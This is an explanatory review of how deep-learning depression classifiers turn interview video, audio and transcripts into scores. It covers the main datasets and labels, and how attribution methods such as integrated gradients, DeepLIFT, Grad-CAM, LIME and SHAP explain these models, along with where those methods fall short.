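# Interpretability of deep-learning depression classifiers: which behavioural cues drive predictions and why explanations are hard to give

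## What depression classifiers take in, what they predict and what it means to explain one

A depression classifier is a machine-learning model that uses a recording of a person, or something they have written, to estimate whether they are depressed. Some classifiers output a yes or no, and others a severity score on a questionnaire's scale. Researchers have been building them since about 2012, mostly in the hope of cheap, repeatable screening where psychologists are scarce. *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (Song, Huo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on these classifiers and on related models that use brain signals. More than half of the papers used deep learning, in which networks of many layers learn patterns directly from the data.

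These networks output a number without giving a reason for it. A doctor whose software reports that a patient is "probably depressed" may want to know whether the result rests on the patient's long silences, a remark about not sleeping, or air conditioning noise. The doctor is asking for a behavioural cue, which is a nameable feature of what a person does or says, such as a long pause, a frown or a word for sadness. In *A systematic review on automated clinical depression diagnosis*, which covers 264 studies, Mao, Wu and Chen (2023) list this lack of transparency among the barriers to clinical use.

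### From a recording to a score

Suppose someone answers an interviewer's questions in front of a webcam for fifteen minutes. The classifier receives video, audio and text from the interview. The video is a series of images of the face, usually cropped around the head. The audio is a waveform or a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. The text is a transcript made by a typist or speech-recognition software.

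Each stream has its own network, called an encoder, which turns each short piece of input (a video frame, a slice of sound, a word) into a vector, or list of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which recombines the numbers from the layer before. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose language model from Google that holds 5,376 numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one) after each of its 62 layers. A transcript of 2,000 tokens therefore produces about 667 million numbers.

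The classifier has to shrink all this to one score. It averages the vectors over time, often with weights that it has also learned, so that each stream ends as a single vector for the whole interview. It joins the three vectors into one, *h*, and the last layer computes a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

A severity model outputs this sum as its estimate of the questionnaire score. A yes-or-no model converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1 and outputs "depressed" if that value is above a threshold. In other designs, each stream produces its own score, and the system merges the scores.

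During training, an algorithm sets the weights by comparing the output with the person's known label and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It goes through the training recordings many times. Nothing in this procedure requires *h*₁₇ to represent a frown or anything else that has a name.

Older systems start from features that people chose and named. For the face, a toolkit such as OpenFace measures gaze, head position and action units (AUs), which are coded facial muscle movements such as AU4 (lowering the brow) and AU12 (pulling up the corners of the lips). For the voice, a standard feature set called eGeMAPS provides 88 acoustic measures of pitch, loudness, voice quality and timing. For the transcript, software counts words in categories such as negative emotion. A fairly simple statistical model then weighs the features.

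*The Androids Corpus* (Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli, 2023) describes two systems that classify speakers as depressed or not from voice recordings. Both cut a recording into 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and describe each window by 32 features, so a minute of speech becomes about 6,000 lists of 32 numbers. The simpler system averages each feature over the whole recording, and a linear classifier gives each average one weight. Anyone can read the 32 weights and see whether, for instance, a quiet voice moves the result towards "depressed". The other system passes the same features, in order, to a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. The network labels overlapping stretches of about 1.3 seconds, and the recording gets the majority label. To produce these labels, the network computes intermediate numbers that, unlike the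 32 input features, have no names.

A clinician may learn little even from a named feature. Of those 32 features, 24 are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compressed description of the sound spectrum, or their rates of change. In *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026) reviewed 68 studies and sorted voice features by how easily a person could understand them. They rated speech rate, pauses and loudness as directly interpretable. They rated jitter, a small irregularity in vocal fold vibration, as partly interpretable because it needs a computer to measure but corresponds to a rough-sounding voice. They placed MFCCs in the lowest tier, with the internal vectors of deep networks, and found no consistent direction in depression from one coefficient to the next.

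An end-to-end model learns from raw or nearly raw video, audio or text rather than from named features. Critics often call such models black boxes. Their owners can inspect every weight and internal vector, but those values have no labels to show what they represent. Song and colleagues list what remains unknown as a result: which behaviours and combinations of behaviours predict depression best, what each of the three streams adds to the others, and why some models do better than others. Many systems fall between the two types, feeding action units or acoustic measures into a deep network. For these, one can at least name the inputs that an explanation points to.

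### Four datasets

Most of the evidence about cues comes from a handful of small collections.

| Dataset | Size | Language | Task | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 189 interviews | English | Answer a virtual interviewer | PHQ-8 (self-report) |
| E-DAIC | 275 interviews | English | Answer a virtual interviewer | PHQ-8 (self-report) |
| AVEC 2014 | 300 videos | German | Read a fable aloud; answer set questions | BDI-II (self-report) |
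| ANDROIDS, interview task | 116 speakers | Italian | Answer a person's questions about everyday life | Psychiatrist's diagnosis |

DAIC-WOZ comes from *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014). WOZ stands for "Wizard of Oz", because participants talk to Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far the interviewer's questions alone reveal the label, reports that Ellie has 191 fixed prompts, ranging from questions about sleep to brief expressions of sympathy. The official split has 107 interviews for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing. E-DAIC extends the collection to 275 people, with 163 for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing, and adds interviews in which Ellie runs without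 an operator.

AVEC 2014 is named after a series of research competitions, the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge. Its 300 clips are short, and each covers one of the two tasks. It includes the original videos of people's faces. DAIC-WOZ withholds its videos for privacy and provides OpenFace's measurements instead. To explain a prediction, researchers using AVEC 2014 can therefore draw a heat map over someone's mouth, while those using DAIC-WOZ can report at most that AU12 or the direction of gaze mattered.

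For ANDROIDS, Tao and colleagues recorded speech on a laptop microphone in the mental health centres where the patients were receiving treatment. The interviewer had instructions to speak as little as possible. The interview task has 64 patients and 52 controls, matched in age, gender and education, which removes some of the easiest ways for a classifier to separate the groups without detecting depression.

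### What the labels measure

The PHQ-8 is a questionnaire about how often a person has had each of eight symptoms in the past two weeks, including low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. Each answer is scored from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 24, and researchers usually treat 10 or more as depressed. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts. The BDI-II has 21 questions, also scored from 0 to 3. *Deep Learning for Depression Recognition with Audiovisual Cues* (He, Niu and colleagues, 2021) lists BDI-II totals up to 13 as minimal depression, 14 to 19 as mild, 20 to 28 as moderate and 29 to 63 as severe.

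A model with either questionnaire as its target learns to predict how people filled in a form. That is close to predicting depression, but people under-report and over-report their symptoms, sometimes on purpose, and He and colleagues add that such forms separate the subtypes of depression poorly. Applying a cut-off loses more detail, because it puts scores of 9 and 10 in different classes but 10 and 24 in the same one. An explanation of why a model put someone in the depressed class may therefore concern a person with barely more symptoms than someone labelled "healthy".

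The ANDROIDS label is instead a psychiatrist's judgement under the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, and it covers several conditions. Of the 64 patients, 22 had major depressive disorder and 15 had bipolar disorder in or after a depressive phase; the rest had reactive depression, mixed anxiety and depression, or other and unspecified forms. Uy and colleagues warn against treating a diagnosis and a symptom score as the same target, and against counting a voice feature as replicated because it is associated with both in the same direction. The choice of target depends a good deal on the field. Two thirds of the 68 voice studies in Uy and colleagues' review used a diagnostic interview or a scale that a clinician filled in. Among the 99 language studies that Mao and colleagues collected, 77 used self-report scales, two used clinicians' diagnoses, and 20 did not state a criterion.

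The label also affects which cues are useful. Ellie asks about sleep, which is also an item on the PHQ-8. A model trained on the transcript can do well by using the participant's own account of sleepless nights, which is essentially a questionnaire answer given in conversation. This is a valid way to predict the label, but it is different from detecting depression from the voice.

### The clinical signs as a yardstick

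Clinicians described depressed speech long before anyone automated the task. In the 56 depression studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed, the usual findings were slower speech, longer or more frequent pauses, a quieter voice, lower or flatter pitch and less speech overall. The language tended to be more self-focused and less positive. Song and colleagues report reduced facial expression, especially fewer smiles and other positive expressions.

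The evidence for these cues is mixed. Some studies found more negative facial expressions in depressed people and others found fewer. *Non-verbal behaviours as predictors for treatment response*, a systematic review, found that only one facial change, more smiling or mouth movement, consistently accompanied patients' improvement, and it found this in four of 18 studies. *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity*, which followed patients through sleep deprivation therapy, found a counterexample to flat pitch as a sign of depression. When patients felt better, their pauses were shorter and their speech was faster, as expected, but their pitch varied less.

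Word-based cues depend on the language. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* compared speakers from Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia and found that depressed participants used fewer words and a more negative tone. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, a study of Korean patients, did not find the well-known rise in "I" and "me". The researchers note that Korean speakers often omit pronouns, and that all the patients already had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which may have weakened the marker.

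With these reservations, the signs are useful for checking explanations. An explanation that a classifier relies on long pauses agrees with decades of observation, while one that it relies on the first two seconds of every file does not. Agreement is weak evidence about the classifier, though, because a sign can be real, present in the recording and related to the label while the network bases its prediction on something else.

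### One label, many symptom profiles

Two people can both be labelled "depressed" and have few symptoms in common. According to *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research*, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five criterion symptoms, one of which must be sad mood or loss of interest. The diagnostic manual lists nine criteria, so two patients who each meet five must share at least one. But several criteria cover opposites, such as sleeping too little or too much, so the patients need not share any symptom in the same form.

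In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, Fried and Nesse (2015) recorded each symptom as present or absent in 3,703 depressed outpatients at the start of STAR*D, a large American treatment trial, and found 1,030 different symptom profiles. Nearly half of these, 501, each belonged to a single patient, and the most common covered 1.8% of the sample. Differences in overall severity did not account for the variety. In a companion review, *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, Fried and Nesse (2015) object to adding symptoms into a total, which makes sense only if depression is a single condition and every symptom is an equally good sign of its severity. On the PHQ-8, 6,728 different sets of answers give the same total of 10.

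Counting profiles can exaggerate how much depression varies, however, because a profile found in one patient counts as much as one shared by hundreds. In *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024) instead looked at how often each profile occurred. According to *The many faces of mental disorders*, a summary on the National Elf Service's mental health research website, the ten most common combinations accounted for 55.4% of the people with depression in a dataset of more than 46,000. *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample* similarly found that eight of the 167 profiles among people who scored 10 or more covered 55.6% of cases. A quarter of these people had all nine symptoms. Depression does vary, but much of the variety comes from many rare combinations that differ from the common ones by a symptom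 or two.

Symptoms also differ from behavioural cues. Insomnia and loss of appetite leave no obvious trace in a face, and two patients with different symptoms might pause and frown in similar ways. *Markers of positive affect and brain state synchrony discriminate melancholic from non-melancholic depression* reports that patients with melancholic depression, a subtype, moved the muscles involved in smiling, including AU12, less than other depressed patients did when filmed watching a stand-up comedian. A classifier that relied on missing smiles would presumably detect the melancholic patients more easily and would need another cue for the rest.

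So a classifier may use different cues to make correct predictions for two people. An explanation that holds for one patient may be wrong for another, and an explanation averaged over patients may not describe any of them.

### Three questions about a model, and two standards for an answer

People who ask for an explanation of a depression classifier may want any of three things, and evidence that provides one often doesn't provide the others.

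Attribution methods address why a model gave a person a particular score on one recording. They give each part of the input a number for its contribution to that prediction. For example, four long silences might have raised the estimate and a laugh in the seventh minute might have lowered it.

An explanation of what a model relies on in general has to hold across people, and collecting explanations of single cases doesn't necessarily provide one. If a raised voice increases the score for half the speakers and reduces it by the same amount for the other half, the average contribution is zero, even though the model uses loudness every time. Experiments that remove a cue from everyone's data and measure the loss in accuracy come closer to showing what the model relies on overall.

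Explaining why one model scores better than another requires comparing the two, and a complete account of either one would not be enough. On the ANDROIDS interview task, for example, a baseline linear classifier using averaged features reached an F1 of 73.6, and a baseline recurrent network reached 84.7. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines how many patients a model finds with how many of the people it flags are patients. Both models received the same 32 features. The network may have gained its 11 points by using the rhythm of speech, which averaging removes. But it can also combine features in ways a linear classifier cannot, and it decides by a vote among hundreds of short stretches of speech, which may make its decisions more stable. Tao and colleagues did not set out to separate these possibilities, and their result is consistent with all of them.

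An explanation can be judged by its *faithfulness*, which is how well it describes what the model computed, and by its *plausibility*, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Suppose a network has learned to recognise the background noise of the clinic where most of the patients were recorded. A heat map that highlights slow, halting speech would seem plausible to a psychiatrist but would be unfaithful, because the network relied on the noise. A faithful map could highlight the silence between sentences, where the noise is easiest to hear, even though this would look like a malfunction.

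Comparing an explanation with the clinical signs of depression tests only its plausibility. Testing its faithfulness requires intervening on the model or its input, for instance by deleting the segment that the explanation identifies as decisive and checking whether the score changes. A psychiatrist's approval cannot replace that check, because psychiatrists know what depression sounds like but have no special knowledge of what the network computed.

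## How attribution methods divide a prediction among its inputs

An attribution method can assign numbers, called attributions, to pixels, words, instants of sound or named features such as average pitch. A saliency map is an image or spectrogram coloured by these numbers.

Attribution is easiest to follow in a linear model, where each feature has one fixed weight. Suppose a model subtracts 0.05 points from its severity estimate for every hertz of a speaker's average pitch, and someone speaks at 180 hertz. Multiplying the weight by the value gives pitch a contribution of −9 points, but this compares the speaker with a voice at 0 hertz, which nobody has. If speakers average 200 hertz, comparing with that average instead gives −0.05 × (180 − 200), or +1 point. Whether pitch is said to lower or raise the estimate therefore depends on the comparison, even for the same voice and model.

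The input that a method uses for comparison is its reference input, often called a baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, conclude that every attribution method depends on choices of this kind. If *f* is the model, *x* the recording, *x*′ the reference and *φ*ᵢ the attribution of part *i*, most methods aim for

*φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₙ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

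Researchers call this property completeness. It fixes the total, and the methods differ in how they divide that total among the inputs. All of them relate the output to the input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) contrasts them with mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computation inside the network.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, measures how fast the output changes when input *i* changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, it equals the input's weight. In a deep network, it varies from one recording to the next. A single backward pass through the layers, the same calculation used in training, computes it for every input at once. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, credit Simonyan and colleagues (2013) with proposing saliency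 maps made from gradients. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which implicitly makes an all-zero input the reference.

Gradients can miss an input's contribution where the model's output has levelled off. For example, a model might add one point for each long pause, up to a maximum of 10. If a speaker makes 20 long pauses, one more or less doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0, even though pauses account for all 10 points. Deleting any single pause and rerunning the model would also give that pause an attribution of 0.

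Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round this by adding up the gradients on the way from the reference to the recording. Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line between the two:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

Here *α* runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the recording. If the reference is a speaker with no pauses, the gradient in the example is 1 until the pause count reaches 10 and 0 from 10 to 20. The average gradient is 0.5, so pauses receive 20 × 0.5 = 10 points.

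Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the baseline and its output at the actual input. The method moves from one to the other in small steps. At each step, the output changes by the sum of every input's gradient times its movement, and these changes add up to the full difference. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the total and use more steps if it is off.

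A curved path between the same two inputs would give the same total but could divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only path that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four sound versions, each from its own set of axioms. These proofs take the reference input as given, so they don't help in choosing one.

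### DeepLIFT and the choice of reference

Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, also measures contributions against a reference but needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the reference and stores the output of every internal unit, then runs it on the recording and notes how far each unit has moved. For a unit that turns an input *x* into an output *y*, the method's Rescale rule defines a multiplier

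*m* = Δ*y* / Δ*x*

where Δ means "difference from the reference". A unit that counts pauses, with a limit of 10, goes from 0 to 20 at its input and from 0 to 10 at its output, so its multiplier is 0.5. DeepLIFT multiplies these numbers along each route from a pixel to the final score and adds up the routes. The result, times the pixel's own difference from the reference, is the pixel's attribution.

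DeepLIFT is fast, but its multipliers depend on how the units inside a network are arranged. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that produce the same output for every input but receive different DeepLIFT attributions for this reason.

DeepLIFT attributions sum to the difference between a model's output for an input and its output for a reference input. If a severity model gives a face 24 points and a blank reference frame 15, the attributions for the face add up to 9, and no pixel receives any of the other 15 points. If the forehead has 3 points, it supplies a third of the attributed total but only an eighth of the score. A face that scored 15, the same as the blank frame, would have attributions that sum to zero however many cues the model used, because those that raised the score would cancel those that lowered it.

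Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues (2026), in *Expresso-AI*, applied DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule to a video model for the AVEC 2014 recordings. They write that the attributions sum to the model's output, but this is true only if the model outputs 0 for the reference input, which they do not name. A severity model need not output 0 for a blank frame, because with every pixel at zero, the score comes entirely from learned constants, such as *b* in the formula for the last layer. Readers can still use the heat maps to compare one region with another, but the maps do not break down the whole score.

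Changing the reference can also move credit between cues. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the model *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, which outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients give different correct answers depending on the reference. Against (0, 0), they assign ½ to each variable. Against (1, 0), they assign 0 to *x*₁ and 1 to *x*₂, because only *x*₂ has changed.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a depression model, the reference might be a blank frame, the average face of people with few symptoms, or the same person at rest, and each gives a different map. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that scores near zero and contains no signal. For object recognition they use a black image, which contains no objects. Depression has no obvious equivalent. A black image lacks smiles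 as well as frowns, and a model trained only on faces may give it almost any score.

The choice of reference matters a great deal for pauses. Both methods multiply by (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ), so any part of the input that equals the reference gets an attribution of exactly 0. If a researcher explains a raw-audio model with digital silence as the reference, a perfectly silent pause gets no credit, even if the model relies only on pauses. The credit goes to the speech around the pause or, in a real recording, to the faint room noise within it.

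*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP, which avoids dependence on one odd reference input by repeating DeepLIFT with a range of references and averaging the results. The averaged contributions sum to the recording's score minus the average score of the references. The researcher still has to choose whose recordings to use as references.

### Grad-CAM and attention weights

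Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. The last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid *A*ᵏ for each detector *k*, showing where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the output *y* over the *Z* cells of each grid to obtain a weight, then adds up the weighted grids:

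*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 cells. Software stretches this grid to the size of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, which is too coarse to separate the corner of the lips from the cheek beside it.

Discarding negative values made sense for Grad-CAM's original task of finding one object in a scene with several, where evidence against "dog" probably came from another object, such as a cat. On a depression severity scale, negative evidence comes from cues that make someone look well, and Grad-CAM leaves it out. A smile that lowered the estimate by 6 points would not appear on the map. Grad-CAM also doesn't use a reference or satisfy completeness, so the brightness of a region doesn't correspond to a number of points.

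Attention weights are part of the model, so researchers get them without any extra calculation. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention for machine translation in 2014. In depression classifiers, it often supplies the learned weights for averaging vectors over time. The network computes a number *e*ₜ for each moment *t* and converts these numbers to positive weights that sum to 1:

*a*ₜ = exp(*e*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*e*ₛ)

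*h* = Σₜ *a*ₜ*h*ₜ

A plot of the attention weights over an interview doesn't by itself show how much each moment contributed to the score. If the last layer is a weighted sum, the score equals Σₜ *a*ₜ(*w*·*h*ₜ) + *b*, where *a*ₜ is the attention weight of moment *t* and *w*·*h*ₜ is the score that moment would add if it had all the weight. Each moment therefore contributes its attention weight times *w*·*h*ₜ. A moment with a weight of 0.6 contributes nothing if *w*·*h*ₜ is 0, while one with a weight of 0.1 contributes 5 points if *w*·*h*ₜ is 50. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't distinguish a moment that raised the score from one that lowered it. Sundararajan and colleagues add that an input can influence the output by other routes, such as the memory of a recurrent network. Researchers who study language models still dispute whether attention counts as an explanation.

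### LIME

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximate the model near one input with a simpler model that a person can read. For a transcript, the software produces thousands of copies with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model *g* that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of each word, by minimising

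Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

over the altered copies *z*. The weight *π*(*z*) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. A limit on the number of words in *g* keeps the explanation short. For an image, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

The reference in LIME is whatever replaces the removed part of the input, and it can have odd effects. For example, deleting "not" from "I have not been sleeping" reverses the sentence's meaning. LIME also relies on random samples, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in the procedure.

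Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, the presence or absence of patches can't explain the label, because the tone is everywhere. Many vocal signs of depression are similarly spread across a whole recording, so removing segments can't show that a model relied on, for example, a uniformly quiet voice.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised a rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Let them join one at a time, credit each with the increase they bring on joining, and average over every possible order. For a model, the participants are the features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only the features in the set *S*. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

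*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(features before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(features before *i*)]

where the sum runs over all *n*! orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that, once *v* is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. They sum to the right total. They give nothing to absent features. And when a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its value does not fall.

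Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features. The 32 features in the ANDROIDS baselines have about 4.3 billion subsets, and the 88 in eGeMAPS have about 3 × 10²⁶. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, tests a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does. It weights the subsets so that the fit would give exact Shapley values if it included every subset.

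The difficulty is in calculating *v*, the model's output when only some features are known, because most networks can't run with a feature missing. The researcher has to choose a replacement value. One option is to intervene, which means taking the value from a reference or from other people's recordings, regardless of the known features. The other is to condition on the known features, which means using only values that occur alongside them in the data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning, but to make the calculation practical they assumed that features are independent, which behavioural cues rarely are. Under that assumption, the two options are equivalent.

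### Two cues that always occur together

Suppose that, in a set of recordings, everyone who makes long pauses also speaks slowly, and nobody does one without the other. Write each cue as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and consider two models:

- Model A computes 10 × pause.
- Model B computes 5 × pause + 5 × slowness.

Both models predict 10 for a speaker with both cues and 0 for a speaker with neither. The data contain no other speakers, so the models make identical predictions and no accuracy measure can distinguish them.

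Take a speaker with both cues and explain Model A's score of 10 by intervention, with 0 as the reference for each cue. With no cues known, the output is 0. With only the pause known, slowness stays at its reference of 0 and the output is 10. With only slowness known, the pause stays at 0 and so does the output. With both, the output is 10. There are two orders:

- If the pause joins first, it adds 10 and slowness then adds 0.
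- If slowness joins first, it adds 0 and the pause then adds 10.

The averages are 10 for the pause and 0 for slowness, which matches Model A's formula. The same steps for Model B give 5 for each.

Explaining Model A by conditioning again starts from 0. With only the pause known, the output is 10, as before. With only slowness known, the expected output is also 10, because slow speakers in the data always make long pauses. Whichever cue is added first contributes 10 and the other contributes nothing, so each cue averages 5 over the two orders, even though Model A does not use slowness. Conditioning also gives 5 and 5 for Model B, so its attributions do not distinguish the two models.

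Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example of the same form to argue against conditioning. They start from the average output over the data instead of the output with both cues absent. If half the speakers have both cues, that average is 5, which leaves 5 points to explain. Conditioning gives each cue 2.5, so the unused cue still gets half the credit. They conclude that Lundberg and Lee had the right approximation but the wrong definition.

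Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on what one wants to know. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditioning also gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it correlates with waist size and other features. That is an error if the goal is to understand the model. In another experiment, they simulated patients' response to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model to predict it. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because conditioning shared credit with informative genes that the model had ignored.

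Intervention is the better choice for finding out which cues a depression classifier uses. But it requires running the model on inputs that match no real person, such as long pauses combined with rapid speech, and training does not determine how a deep network should respond to them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious fault of intervention, and the need to model how features relate as a serious fault of conditioning. *Null importance* (2026) shows that even the meaning of a zero value depends entirely on the choice of *v*, so a report that "SHAP gave speech rate no importance" is incomplete unless it names the version used.

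### Many models fit the same recordings

Models A and B belong to a large family of models that compute *w* × pause + (10 − *w*) × slowness. Every value of *w* gives the same predictions on these recordings. With *w* = 15, the formula is 15 × pause − 5 × slowness, and a faithful explanation would show that slow speech counts *against* depression. The table includes this model as Model C, along with Model D, which adds 10 points only when both cues are present.

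| Model | Both cues | Pause only | Slowness only | Shapley values by intervention (pause, slowness) | Shapley values by conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 × pause | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| B: 5 × pause + 5 × slowness | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| C: 15 × pause − 5 × slowness | 10 | 15 | −5 | 15, −5 | 5, 5 |
| D: 10 × pause × slowness | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Whether training produces A or B may have little to do with depression. Many training procedures penalise large weights, and a penalty on squared weights favours B because it is smaller for B (5² + 5² = 50) than for A (10² = 100). Chen and colleagues note that lasso, a method that pushes weights to exactly zero, tends to pick a few features from a correlated group, while elastic net, which adds a squared penalty, spreads the weight among them. An attribution study of two such models could report different "important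 cues" only because the penalties differed. In deep networks, the random starting weights can have a similar effect.

Real cues are not perfectly correlated, so in principle enough data would distinguish the models. But depression datasets are small. The DAIC-WOZ test set has 47 interviews, so classifying one more person correctly raises accuracy by about two percentage points, and models that rely on quite different cues can easily have the same accuracy.

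Ribeiro and colleagues created such ties deliberately. They added ten meaningless features to a text dataset. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of models until the two models' validation accuracy differed by less than 0.1% and their test accuracy by at least 5%. One model in each pair relied more on the added features, which no longer helped predict the class in the test data.

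One classifier may therefore rely on pauses and another, equally accurate, on speech rate, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of each does not establish which cue is more closely related to depression. Training the model several times and comparing the attributions would show whether the result is stable. Agreement would still be weak evidence about depression, because all the models could share the same penalty and design.

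### Effects that exist only in combination

Models B and D have the same Shapley values but behave differently. In B, each cue adds 5 points by itself. In D, neither cue adds anything without the other, but together they add 10 points, which the Shapley rule splits equally between them. A list of one number per cue can't distinguish the two models because it doesn't record the effect of combining cues.

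Methods also differ in how they divide a joint effect. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with an input of (1, 3) and a reference of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the reference to the input, whereas Shapley values assign ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective" and acknowledge that integrated gradients do not address interactions between inputs.

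Some methods measure what single values leave out. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) discusses Shapley residuals, which capture interactions within the model when the researcher intervenes on features, and dependence between features when the researcher conditions on them. Other indices assign a value to every pair of features, but the 88 measures in eGeMAPS form 3,828 pairs, and a clinician is unlikely to read them all. Combinations may well matter in depression, since the same silence can mean something different after a question about sleep than after a request to recall a happy memory.

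### From a pixel to a behaviour

An attribution for a named feature refers to something a clinician may recognise, whereas one for a pixel gives only a location. If a saliency map highlights the mouth, the model may have responded to a smile, the lack of one, speech movements, a beard or a shadow. A bright band at 200 hertz on a spectrogram could be the pitch of a voice or the hum of a machine. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their Grad-CAM map shows where the cat is in an image but not why the network chose "tiger cat" over other kinds of cat.

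Attributions are often easier to interpret for medical images than for signs of depression. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the attributions clustered on spots that looked like lesions. A lesion is visible and has a location, so a specialist can inspect the highlighted spot. Signs of depression often lack a location. Flat expression is a lack of movement over several minutes, and slow speech depends on how many words a person says in a given time. The attribution method doesn't identify either sign, so a researcher has to infer it from the map.

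### Finding errors and forming hypotheses

Defenders of attribution can reply that an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course ten of its predictions, including two mistakes. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue, and ten trusted the classifier. Afterward, 25 mentioned snow or the background, and only three trusted the classifier. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the question again, but the effect is large.

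In a similar case involving depression, Moreno and colleagues found high attributions on headsets and microphones, and suspected that people wearing them were more often labelled depressed in the training videos. This finding is useful despite the problems above. A headset is a visible object, so it is easy to identify from the highlighted pixels. It should have no influence on the score, so researchers have reason for concern even without knowing its exact share. They can also check the finding directly by hiding the headset and seeing whether the score changes.

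Attributions are most useful for finding errors when the suspected cue has a specific location in the input, should not affect the prediction, and can be tested separately. They are much less useful for showing that a model has no errors. For example, if a model relied on the echo of a clinic's room, its attributions could fall on the patient's speech, which carries the echo.

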